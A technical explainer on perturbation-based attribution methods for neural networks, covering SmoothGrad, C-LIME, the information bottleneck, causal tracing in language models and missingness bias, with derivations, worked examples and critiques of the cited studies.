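
Schulz and colleagues compared their method with ten others on ImageNet. In the degradation test, they replaced image tiles with a constant colour, starting once with the highest attributions and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two score curves. In the second test, they measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The figures are for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels and $\beta=10/k$, where $k$ is the number of features in the layer.

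| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Occlusion, 14 × 14 | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

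On degradation, the information bottleneck is practically level with Guided Grad-CAM, a method that combines gradients with the outputs of a late layer. This comparison may overstate the information bottleneck's performance, because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on the degradation score but ran the other methods with their inventors' settings. In the box test, the information bottleneck beats the best rival by a large margin, 0.152 for both networks. But the box marks where the object is, and the network may have used evidence elsewhere in the image. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, for example, a correct explanation would highlight the tracks, outside the box. Schulz and colleagues did not include LIME in their comparison.

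They also trained a second network to predict the mask directly, which produces a heat map without a search. This network scored lower on both tests, and they recommend the search. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the same mixture to text. It adds the noise to a hidden layer of a transformer and sums the remaining information over each token's features to give the token a single score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) starts from the same trade-off but looks for the informative features in the input itself.

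## Adding Gaussian noise instead of removing parts

Noise can also be added to an input instead of replacing part of it. Each noisy copy is $x+\varepsilon$, where each entry of $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the frog's face stays visible in every copy, so there is no gap to fill. These copies show how the score responds to small changes in the input's values, rather than to the removal of a part.

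### SmoothGrad

The usual measure of sensitivity is the gradient, which has one entry for each input value. The gradient of an image network tends to look like scattered specks when drawn as a picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates at a scale too small to matter. They added noise with σ = 0.01 to a photograph and examined the images along the straight line from the original to the noisy version. A person could not tell these images apart, and the network classified all of them correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply.

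Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For example, suppose the score is $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$. It never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Over many noisy copies of $x$ with σ = 0.1, the cosine term averages out and the average derivative is close to 1, the slope a person would read off a graph.

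With few copies, the average is rough. Each derivative in this example typically differs from 1 by about 7, so the mean of 50 has an error of about $7/\sqrt{50}\approx 1$. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites a conclusion by Seo and colleagues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. That cannot be right with unlimited copies, because the formula is then a Gaussian average of the gradient by definition, but it may fairly describe runs with few copies on a jagged function. A program that reports absolute values must take them after averaging. If it takes them before averaging, positive and negative slopes don't cancel, and the example gives about 6.4 instead of 1.

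Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for the maps, so they judged them by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. This is weak evidence that the maps are more accurate. They acknowledge that a network might really depend on pixels scattered across the picture, and that the noise might improve the maps for some other reason, such as affecting some textures differently from others.

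### C-LIME

C-LIME (Continuous LIME) uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but needs only the model's scores, not its gradients. As Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) define it in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, the method draws copies $a$ from a normal distribution centred on $x$, records $f(a)$ for each, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It uses no masks or superpixels. The fit has no penalty on large coefficients, and it weights all copies equally because they are already concentrated around $x$.

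With a single feature, the fit chooses a slope $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(a)-b-w\,(a-x))^2\bigr]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=\mathbb E[f(a)]$, because $a-x$ averages zero. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\mathbb E[(a-x)f(a)]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

The covariance is positive if the score tends to be high when the feature is high. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the noise gives a slope.

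### Why the two methods agree

The link to SmoothGrad is Stein's lemma, a fact about the normal distribution. The density $p(a)$ of a normal distribution with mean $x$ satisfies

$$p'(a)=-\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$$

One can therefore replace $(a-x)\,p(a)$ with $-\sigma^2p'(a)$ in the covariance and integrate by parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))=\int (a-x)f(a)\,p(a)\,da=-\sigma^2\!\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da=\sigma^2\!\int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da$$

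The boundary term vanishes because the Gaussian density falls to zero faster than any reasonable score grows. The last integral is the average derivative over the noisy copies. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ shows that the slope of the linear fit equals the average gradient.

The argument carries over to many features. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, least squares gives $\Sigma w=\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$, and the multivariate lemma gives $\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))=\Sigma\,\mathbb E[\nabla f(a)]$. With unlimited copies, both methods therefore produce

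$$\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$$

This is the main result of Agarwal and colleagues. It holds for any invertible $\Sigma$, so the noise can differ in size across features, or be correlated to keep combinations such as income and loan size plausible. If the noise is independent across features, each coefficient depends only on the covariance between its feature and the score.

For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=1$ with σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad averages the derivative $3a^2$, which gives $3(x^2+\sigma^2)=3.75$. For C-LIME, write $a=1+0.5z$ with a standard normal $z$ and expand the cube:

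$$a^3=1+1.5z+0.75z^2+0.125z^3$$

The terms in $z$ and $z^3$ have covariances of 1.5 and 0.375 with $z$, and the others have none. The covariance with $a$ is therefore $0.5\times1.875=0.9375$, and dividing by $\sigma^2=0.25$ again gives 3.75. The gradient at $x=1$ is only 3. The noisy copies also fall on steeper parts of the curve, so neither method estimates the gradient at the point itself.

### Models with jumps

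Now suppose the score is 0 below a threshold at 1 and 1 above it, and the case to be explained is at $x=0$. The derivative is zero in every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives 0. C-LIME gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_1^\infty a\,p(a)\,da=\frac{\varphi(1/\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is 0.108 for σ = 0.5 and 0.242 for σ = 1, so the two methods disagree however many copies they use.

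Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function. The version of Stein's lemma in their appendix requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The step function meets both conditions, since its derivative is zero everywhere except at one point, but the equality fails for it. The missing condition is absolute continuity, which means the function is the integral of its derivative. Integration by parts requires absolute continuity, which rules out jumps.

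Networks built from ReLUs satisfy the condition because a ReLU is continuous despite its kink. Decision trees, random forests and services that return only a label don't satisfy it. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are both useless for these models, but C-LIME can still detect thresholds that the noise is large enough to cross.

### Sensitivity is not the effect of absence

For a linear model, both methods return the pixels' weights, whatever the picture looks like. An attribution from removal also depends on the pixel's value and the value that replaces it. A black pixel with a large weight therefore gets a large attribution from added noise, but zero attribution if removal means replacing pixels with black. Both attributions are correct, but the first measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, while the second measures how much the pixel contributes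 compared with black.

Some programs multiply the gradient by the input, which for a linear model gives the same result as filling parts of the image with black. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black ball on a white background would not show up in the explanation, even if the network depended on it.

The two methods differ more when parts of the image are redundant. If either the frog's face or its feet are enough for a high score, mild noise leaves both recognisable and the score constant, so every coefficient is zero, whereas LIME's random masks give both parts positive coefficients. Saturation has a similar effect. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the score stops rising at $x=0.5$, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives $2\times P(a<0.5)\approx 0.012$ at $x=1$, hardly better than the plain gradient, which is zero.

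C-LIME is also impractical for raw pixels. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, least squares needs at least 150,529 queries to determine the coefficients. Adding one shared random value to all the pixels in each superpixel would reduce the number of coefficients to about 50, but these would describe sensitivity to the superpixel's brightness, not its texture. C-LIME is better suited to tables with a few dozen numerical columns.

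### Stability and the number of copies

Averaging should make an explanation less sensitive to tiny changes in the input. Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, then moving the input by a distance $\Delta$ changes the expected explanation by at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\Delta$$

The constant 0.5 in the bound is too small. For $f(x)=|x|$, whose gradient has length 1, the expected explanation is the probability that a copy is positive minus the probability that it is negative. At $x=0$ this difference changes at a rate of $2\varphi(0)/\sigma\approx 0.8/\sigma$, which is more than $0.5/\sigma$. The proof loses a factor of two when it converts a difference between two densities into a total variation distance. Restoring that factor gives a bound of $G/\sigma$, and a sharper argument gives $0.8\,G/\sigma$. The rest of the conclusion still holds, since the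 bound does not grow with the number of features and doubling σ halves it.

Real runs use a limited number of copies, and the two methods then differ. For a tolerated error $\epsilon$, a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$, $d$ features and an unspecified constant $C$, Agarwal and colleagues give these sufficient numbers of copies:

$$n_{\text{SmoothGrad}}\ge C\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac d\delta,\qquad n_{\text{C-LIME}}\ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\left(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\ \lVert x\rVert,\ 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}$$

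For SmoothGrad, halving the tolerated error requires four times as many noisy copies, and the number of features hardly matters. For C-LIME, the required number of copies grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features and becomes enormous when σ is very small or very large. Part of C-LIME's requirement is an artefact of the proof. The formula gives an infinite number of copies at $x=0$, even though shifting the zero point of a scale cannot affect a fit that includes a constant.

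Their experiments used a simulated dataset with two features, records of Polish companies with 15 features for predicting bankruptcy, and online shopping sessions with 11 features for predicting a purchase. The models were networks with two layers of ten units each. At σ = 1, the two methods' explanations were close after about 100 copies. To test stability, they compared the explanation of each case with those of ten slightly altered neighbours. The largest difference approached zero as the number of copies grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off sooner, at about 200 copies.

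Both methods converged faster with smaller noise, although the C-LIME formula suggests the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. The formula assumes only that the scores lie between −1 and 1, so it also has to cover functions with jumps. Near a jump, the linear fit stays poor however small σ is, and the error in its slope grows as σ shrinks. For a smooth function, the error falls because the function is closer to linear in a smaller neighbourhood. The networks in the experiments used a smooth activation function, so the experiments did not test functions with jumps.

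Their finding that SmoothGrad converges faster also depends on the model. For $x^3$ at $x=1$, with σ = 0.5 and 100 copies, the typical error is about 0.32 for SmoothGrad and 0.50 for C-LIME. For $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, with σ = 0.1 and 50 copies, it is about 1 for SmoothGrad and 0.01 for C-LIME, because the sine term changes the score by at most 0.01 but the derivative by up to 10.

### Choosing σ

The noise scale σ determines which features of the model an explanation can detect. For a step at a distance of 1 from the input being explained, the C-LIME coefficient is about 0.000007 at σ = 0.2, rises to its maximum of 0.242 at σ = 1, and falls to 0.176 at σ = 2. In general, the coefficient is largest when σ equals the distance from the input to the step.

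Changing σ can also flip the sign of a coefficient from added noise, as changing the kernel width can in LIME. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 and drops by 1 at a distance of 1. The coefficient is +0.24 with σ = 0.1 and −0.20 with σ = 1, so it means little unless σ is reported with it.

For Inception, Smilkov and colleagues found by eye that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between a clear map and a recognisable picture, though the ideal value varied between images. That is 0.1 to 0.2 for pixel values from 0 to 1, but 0.4 to 0.8 for normalised inputs that run from −1.8 for black to 2.2 for white. Using 0.1 to 0.2 on the normalised inputs would leave the maps nearly as speckled as they were without noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that adding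 noise makes the explanation slightly less local. It also notes that the noisy copies should stay within the permitted range, but clipping them pulls white and black pixels towards grey, so the copies no longer average out to the original picture.

Each column of a table needs its own σ, since one value cannot suit both age in years and income in dollars. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled every column to a standard deviation of 1 and then added noise with the same standard deviation. With 15 features, a noisy copy is typically $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ away from the original, while two unrelated companies would be about 5.5 apart if the columns were independent. This is a very wide neighbourhood for a local explanation. If the aim is to test whether measurement error would change a prediction, the size of that error is a natural choice for σ.

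A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients more when the noise is smaller. By Agarwal and colleagues' formula, a penalty $\lambda$ on the average loss multiplies every coefficient by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. If the loss is summed over 1,000 noisy copies instead of averaged, a penalty of 1 corresponds to $\lambda=0.001$, which shrinks the coefficients by 9% at $\sigma=0.1$ but by 71% at $\sigma=0.02$.

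### Where tabular LIME draws its samples

According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018), LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, whichever row of a table it is explaining. Only the proximity weights make the fit local, and their default kernel width is $\nu=0.75\sqrt d$ for $d$ features.

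The combined effect is easy to calculate for standardised features. Multiplying the sampling density by the Gaussian proximity weight gives another bell curve, with

$$\text{centre}=\frac{x}{1+\nu^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\nu^2}{1+\nu^2}$$

With unlimited copies, the weighted fit is therefore the same as a C-LIME fit around this new centre. For 15 features, $\nu^2$ is about 8.4, so a company two standard deviations above average in every column gets an explanation centred 0.21 standard deviations above average. By Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, the coefficients of a smooth model are then its average gradients over nearly the entire dataset. (The calculation leaves out the library's default step of sorting each numerical feature into ranges, which C-LIME also omits.)

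Laugel and colleagues found the problem when they trained a random forest on the two half-moons, a standard test set whose two classes form interlocking crescents, and used LIME to explain three predictions in different places. The three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes, close to the overall direction of the boundary, although the forest's boundary ran differently near each case. Features that matter across the whole dataset had hidden those that matter only near a particular case.

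Narrowing the kernel to fix this wastes most of the samples. With 15 features and $\nu=0.5$, 5,000 copies carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones for a case with average feature values, and even less for an unusual case. C-LIME avoids this waste by drawing the copies around the case.

Laugel and colleagues proposed a different method, Local Surrogate. It searches outwards from the case for the nearest point that the model classifies differently, then fits a linear model to points drawn evenly from a sphere around that point. They measured how well each surrogate reproduced the model's decisions near the original case, with 1 as a perfect score.

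| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width helped substantially only with the half-moons, which have two features, consistent with the calculation above. The size of Local Surrogate's lead is less certain, because Laugel and colleagues give the radius of the test neighbourhood as 0.05 of the largest distance in one place and 0.2 in another. They also measure agreement about the class, which a fit at the boundary is designed to achieve. For a case far from any boundary, Local Surrogate describes how the decision would flip but does little to explain why the score is 0.93 and not 0.88.

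### Noise in the word embeddings of language models

Gaussian noise can't be added to a word directly, but a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and noise can be added to those numbers. Causal tracing does this to find the parts of a model that take part in recalling a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

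1. In the clean run, the program stores every internal state of the model.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, it keeps the noise but puts back one stored state, at one token and one layer, and records how much of the probability returns.

The method therefore attributes the answer to an internal state rather than a word. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability for the correct answer from about 27% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the outputs of ten layers' feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, brought back up to 6.6 points at that token. Doing the same for attention, which moves information between tokens,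 brought back up to 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

Restoration tests whether a state is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the reverse experiment, which puts a corrupted state into a clean run, tests whether the state is necessary, and that the two experiments can give very different results. The reverse experiment is usually called "noising", even when it involves no Gaussian noise.

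Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the embeddings. With noise of only one standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to trace anything. Noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings worked, as did uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations, though with smaller effects. Uniform noise would be expected to have a weaker effect, since its standard deviation is only 1.7 times that of the embeddings.

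Causal tracing adds this noise to destroy information about the word. SmoothGrad's noise, at 10% to 20% of the pixel range, is roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations of a typical picture, and causal tracing uses about four to eight times as much. The word is still recoverable, however, because a noised embedding has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ with the original. If embeddings behaved like independent random vectors, the similarity with any other word would be around 0.025 in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, so a search for the nearest embedding could still identify the token. The model fails because its training never included such vectors, so part of the measured effect may come from unfamiliar input instead of missing information.

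### Swapping words instead of adding noise

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared Gaussian noise with a corruption that produces ordinary text. It replaced the subject with a related one of the same length in tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of facts. The feed-forward modules of GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but when the subject was swapped, the peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out.

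Some of the peak also came from restoring several adjacent layers together. In most of the combinations Zhang and Nanda tried, this gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, however, word swaps gave a more concentrated result than noise did.

Their best evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it. On 500 unaltered sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When Gaussian noise was added to the second "John" instead, their attention split almost evenly between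 the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

Zhang and Nanda then restored a set of earlier heads that control the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run, this brought the model's preference for the right name to 1.04 after a word swap but only 0.49 after noise. Noise also made one early head appear to harm the answer, although previous work had shown that it helps.

They recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement exists and using noise otherwise. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Some of the difference may also arise because the two methods test different things. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum keeps what the two share, such as being a famous landmark in a European capital, so the tracing only finds states that distinguish them. Strong noise also disturbs the shared information, so restoration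 should have a larger effect.

### How researchers have used embedding noise since

The factor of three has become a convention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and re-estimates the standard deviation for each model. Re-estimating matters because embeddings differ in scale. Meng and colleagues used noise of 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) applies the same rule to Llama, Mistral and Pythia, and gives a single figure of about 0.3.

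Papers differ more in how many times they draw the noise. Meng and colleagues averaged over several samples. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses ten, and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses one for each fact. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) draws the noise once and keeps it fixed for all experiments. A fixed draw has the same drawback as a fixed noise image.

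Noise sometimes has almost no effect, which can inflate scores that divide by that effect. If the noise moves an answer by 0.01 and a restored state moves it by 0.05, the recovery is 500%. *Trust, but Don't Verify* limits extreme scores by replacing those beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles with the values at those percentiles. Lu and colleagues kept only facts that had a single-token answer and on which the noise had enough effect. To find 256 such facts for each model, they had to go through 390 facts for one and 581 for the other. Their results therefore apply to facts that noise can disrupt.

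The experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. In one Qwen3 model, restoring a single expert recovered 51.4% as much as restoring its whole layer, but the correct answer never returned to first place. In Mixtral, the corresponding expert did worse than others active in the same layer. Changing the noise scale did not change this pattern.

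Studies conflict on whether sensitivity to small embedding noise can expose false answers. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) reports that this sensitivity separates facts from stubborn errors, and that performance changes by less than 2% for noise between 0.001 and 1. *False Fixed Points* (2025) found no clear difference in sensitivity between confident correct answers and confident wrong ones, whether with noise of 0.01, larger noise, or rewordings with the same meaning. The two papers used different models and measures, so neither result refutes the other.

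Noise that sounds small can be large relative to the embedding. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, noise of 0.1 was over 14 times as long as the embedding itself for Llama-3-8B. If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, the ratio is this large because a typical entry of the embedding is only about 0.007. The paper attributes the ratio to the thousands of dimensions, but both lengths grow with the square root of the dimension, so the dimension cancels out. At the upper end of the tested range, practically nothing of the original embedding remains, so the measurement can no longer be called local.

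Other researchers avoid noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a transformer that finds formulas for data, rejects noise as out of distribution and replaces internal states with averages over 1,000 equations or with states from related tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupts prompts by replacing or misspelling words. Restoring states position by position requires the original and corrupted prompts to have the same number of tokens, so it discards every pair whose lengths differ. Gaussian noise never changes the number of tokens, which remains its main practical advantage for text.

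## When altered inputs are unlike the training data

Removal-based explanations replace parts of an image with a fill and assume that the fill is neutral, so that a drop in the model's score measures the loss of the replaced parts. The main objection is that filled images are unlike the training data, so the score may also reflect the fill's colour, its edges or the pattern of filled patches. The surrogate then attributes the whole change in the score to the removed parts.

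This error can be harmless. Suppose a bird adds 0.6 to a score, nothing else in the picture matters, and filling any patch lowers the score by a further 0.02. The bird then gets a coefficient of 0.62 and each background patch gets 0.02, so the ranking is still correct. The ranking fails when the fill disturbs the network more in some places than in others.

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* gives an example. The network VGG19 assigned a probability of 0.44 to the correct class for a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. Replacing part of the background with Gaussian samples lowered the probability to 0.16, a drop of 0.28, while replacing the bird lowered it to 0.19, a drop of 0.25. A user who judged importance by the size of the drop would conclude that the network relied slightly more on the background than on the bird.

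The paper attributes the first drop to the unnatural look of the filled picture. As evidence, it repeats the test with realistic patches generated by a neural network, and the new background hardly changes the score. This supports the objection but doesn't prove it, because ptarmigans live in particular landscapes and VGG19 may use the landscape as a cue. A realistic fill would replace the missing landscape with more of the same, restoring that cue along with the natural look.

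### Prediction difference analysis

The Gaussian samples in the ptarmigan case were already an attempt to avoid unnatural fills. They come from prediction difference analysis, a method that Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, built on earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The method draws each fill from a normal distribution that depends on the neighbouring pixels:

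1. Choose a window of 10 by 10 pixels, and a block of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw new contents for the window, given the ring of pixels between the two squares.
3. Run the network on the altered picture, repeat with ten draws, and average the class probability.
4. Compare this average with the original probability, then move the window and start again. Each pixel's attribution is its average over all the windows that covered it.

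The comparison uses the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and is called the weight of evidence:

$$\mathrm{WE}=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{original}}}{1-p_{\text{original}}}-\log_2\frac{p_{\text{filled}}}{1-p_{\text{filled}}}$$

In these units the ptarmigan's background scores 2.0 and the bird 1.7, so the order is still wrong.

For step 2, let $w$ stand for the window and $r$ for the ring. If pixels followed a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the window's contents given the ring would also be normal, with

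$$\text{mean}=\mu_w+\Sigma_{wr}\Sigma_{rr}^{-1}(x_r-\mu_r),\qquad \text{covariance}=\Sigma_{ww}-\Sigma_{wr}\Sigma_{rr}^{-1}\Sigma_{rw}$$

The mean extends the ring's colours into the window, which is a clear improvement on plain noise. Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with pasting in patches from the same position in other photographs. Judging by eye, they found that the conditional samples gave maps more concentrated on the object. The pasted patches gave too much importance to pixels that could easily be predicted from their neighbours.

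The fills still look wrong partly because the covariance formula doesn't contain $x_r$, so the samples vary by the same amount whether the ring shows smooth snow or dense grass. Real patches differ greatly in how much they vary, and a single covariance makes the fill too rough for the snow and too shapeless for the grass. The fill also depends on nothing beyond the ring, which is only two pixels wide on each side. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) makes both criticisms, arguing that a Gaussian is a poor model of natural images and that the same local patch can mean different things in different scenes.

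Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that replacing a single pixel measurably changed the prediction. They took this as a sign that the classifier is sensitive to small changes. If so, even a slightly unnatural fill can affect an attribution.

The method is also slow. A 10-pixel window has 215 × 215 positions in a 224 × 224 picture, so ten draws at each position require about 462,000 queries, compared with LIME's 1,000. Explaining one picture took 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

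### Crosswords and mazes

Jain and colleagues measured missingness bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed patches in random order, most relevant first, or least relevant first, using a gradient map to rank relevance. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

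The ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", when half of each picture was removed. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares looks rather like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

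Jain and colleagues also checked whether the wrong labels were at least related to the right ones, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original. Image LIME removes half the superpixels on average, so most of its altered copies would be well past that point for such a network.

Filling with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and had a separate problem, since a person could still roughly recognise completely blurred pictures. Larger patches also reduced the bias. The bias persisted with superpixels and appeared in VGG-16, InceptionV3 and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes.

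Jain and colleagues tested the effect on LIME by explaining each picture with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to either zero or the maximum. They compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, two explanations of the same prediction agreed barely more than two random lists would. Missingness bias may not explain all of this disagreement, because even LIME's coefficients for a linear model depend on the fill colour. But most users pick one colour without a reason, which gives them little reason to trust the resulting list. Removing the top-ranked patches also changed the ResNet's predictions about as quickly with a random ranking as with LIME's.

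### Transformers that can drop patches

The transformer kept most of its original predictions even after losing large parts of the image, and when a prediction changed, the new label was usually a related one. This is because attention computes a weighted average of the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, dropping the last one raises the other two to 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps their proportions. Painting it black instead may leave it with some of the weight, so the content of a black square enters the average. A convolutional filter can't leave out a pixel and adjust the rest.

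A picture with half its tokens missing is still unlike the training pictures, so dropping tokens could also cause bias. Jain and colleagues tested this by retraining both networks on pictures with half the patches removed. The retrained ResNet behaved very differently from the original, but the retrained transformer behaved much as it had before, which suggests that missing tokens had not disturbed it much.

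Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer too, it showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than with dropped tokens. With dropped tokens, the transformer's LIME explanations necessarily agreed perfectly across all eight colours, because the colour never enters the calculation.

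Dropping tokens is less precise with superpixels, because their outlines rarely follow the grid of 16-pixel squares. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a masked superpixel touched, which removes more of the picture than the mask specifies.

A further test removed the people from 21,634 photographs and measured whether the labels for other objects changed. The transformer's labels were more consistent. Not every change is necessarily an error, though, because a rider can be legitimate evidence that an object is a skateboard.

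Retraining also helps convolutional networks. After retraining, the ResNet's own LIME explanations did better than random ones in the removal test. However, the retrained ResNet is a different model, so an explanation of its predictions may not apply to the one people use.

### Brain scans, exam questions and multimodal models

Transformers also have this problem when the fill is black. Sridhar and colleagues trained a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. An explanation built from such copies would wrongly attribute the diagnosis to the irrelevant patches. Across many scans, most of the errors were towards "healthy".

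To measure this shift, they compare how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs, $q_c$, with how often it does so on the originals, $p_c$:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If half the original scans are labelled "healthy" but 90% of the altered ones are, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx0.37$. The measure can miss serious errors because it compares only the proportion of scans with each label. A model that, after masking, called every healthy brain diseased and every diseased brain healthy would have a bias of zero on a balanced dataset.

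Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw outputs $z$ (the values it later converts into probabilities) to $Wz+b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction for the intact one. With two classes, the correction has six parameters. The best values are easy to find because the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. Since the bias grows with the share of missing features, they recommend a separate correction for each share.

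They tested MCal on medical images, on exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and on tables classified by XGBoost, which combines decision trees. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or modifying the transformer did. With MCal, the patches that LIME ranked highest on brain scans also preserved the model's confidence on their own more often. A model's built-in treatment of missing values doesn't always prevent the bias. XGBoost accepts blank entries, but leaving entries blank made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

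MCal is fitted to reproduce the original label even for copies in which the tumour is covered, so it partly rewards guessing. The correction is also limited when LIME is fitted to the raw outputs, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments. In that case, $b$ changes only the surrogate's constant, and a single $W$ can only recombine coefficients that LIME would have found anyway. The correction can do more when LIME is fitted to probabilities, because converting outputs into probabilities is nonlinear.

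Sridhar and colleagues also note that someone can exploit this weakness to build a model that uses attributes such as race or gender but looks harmless under these explanations.

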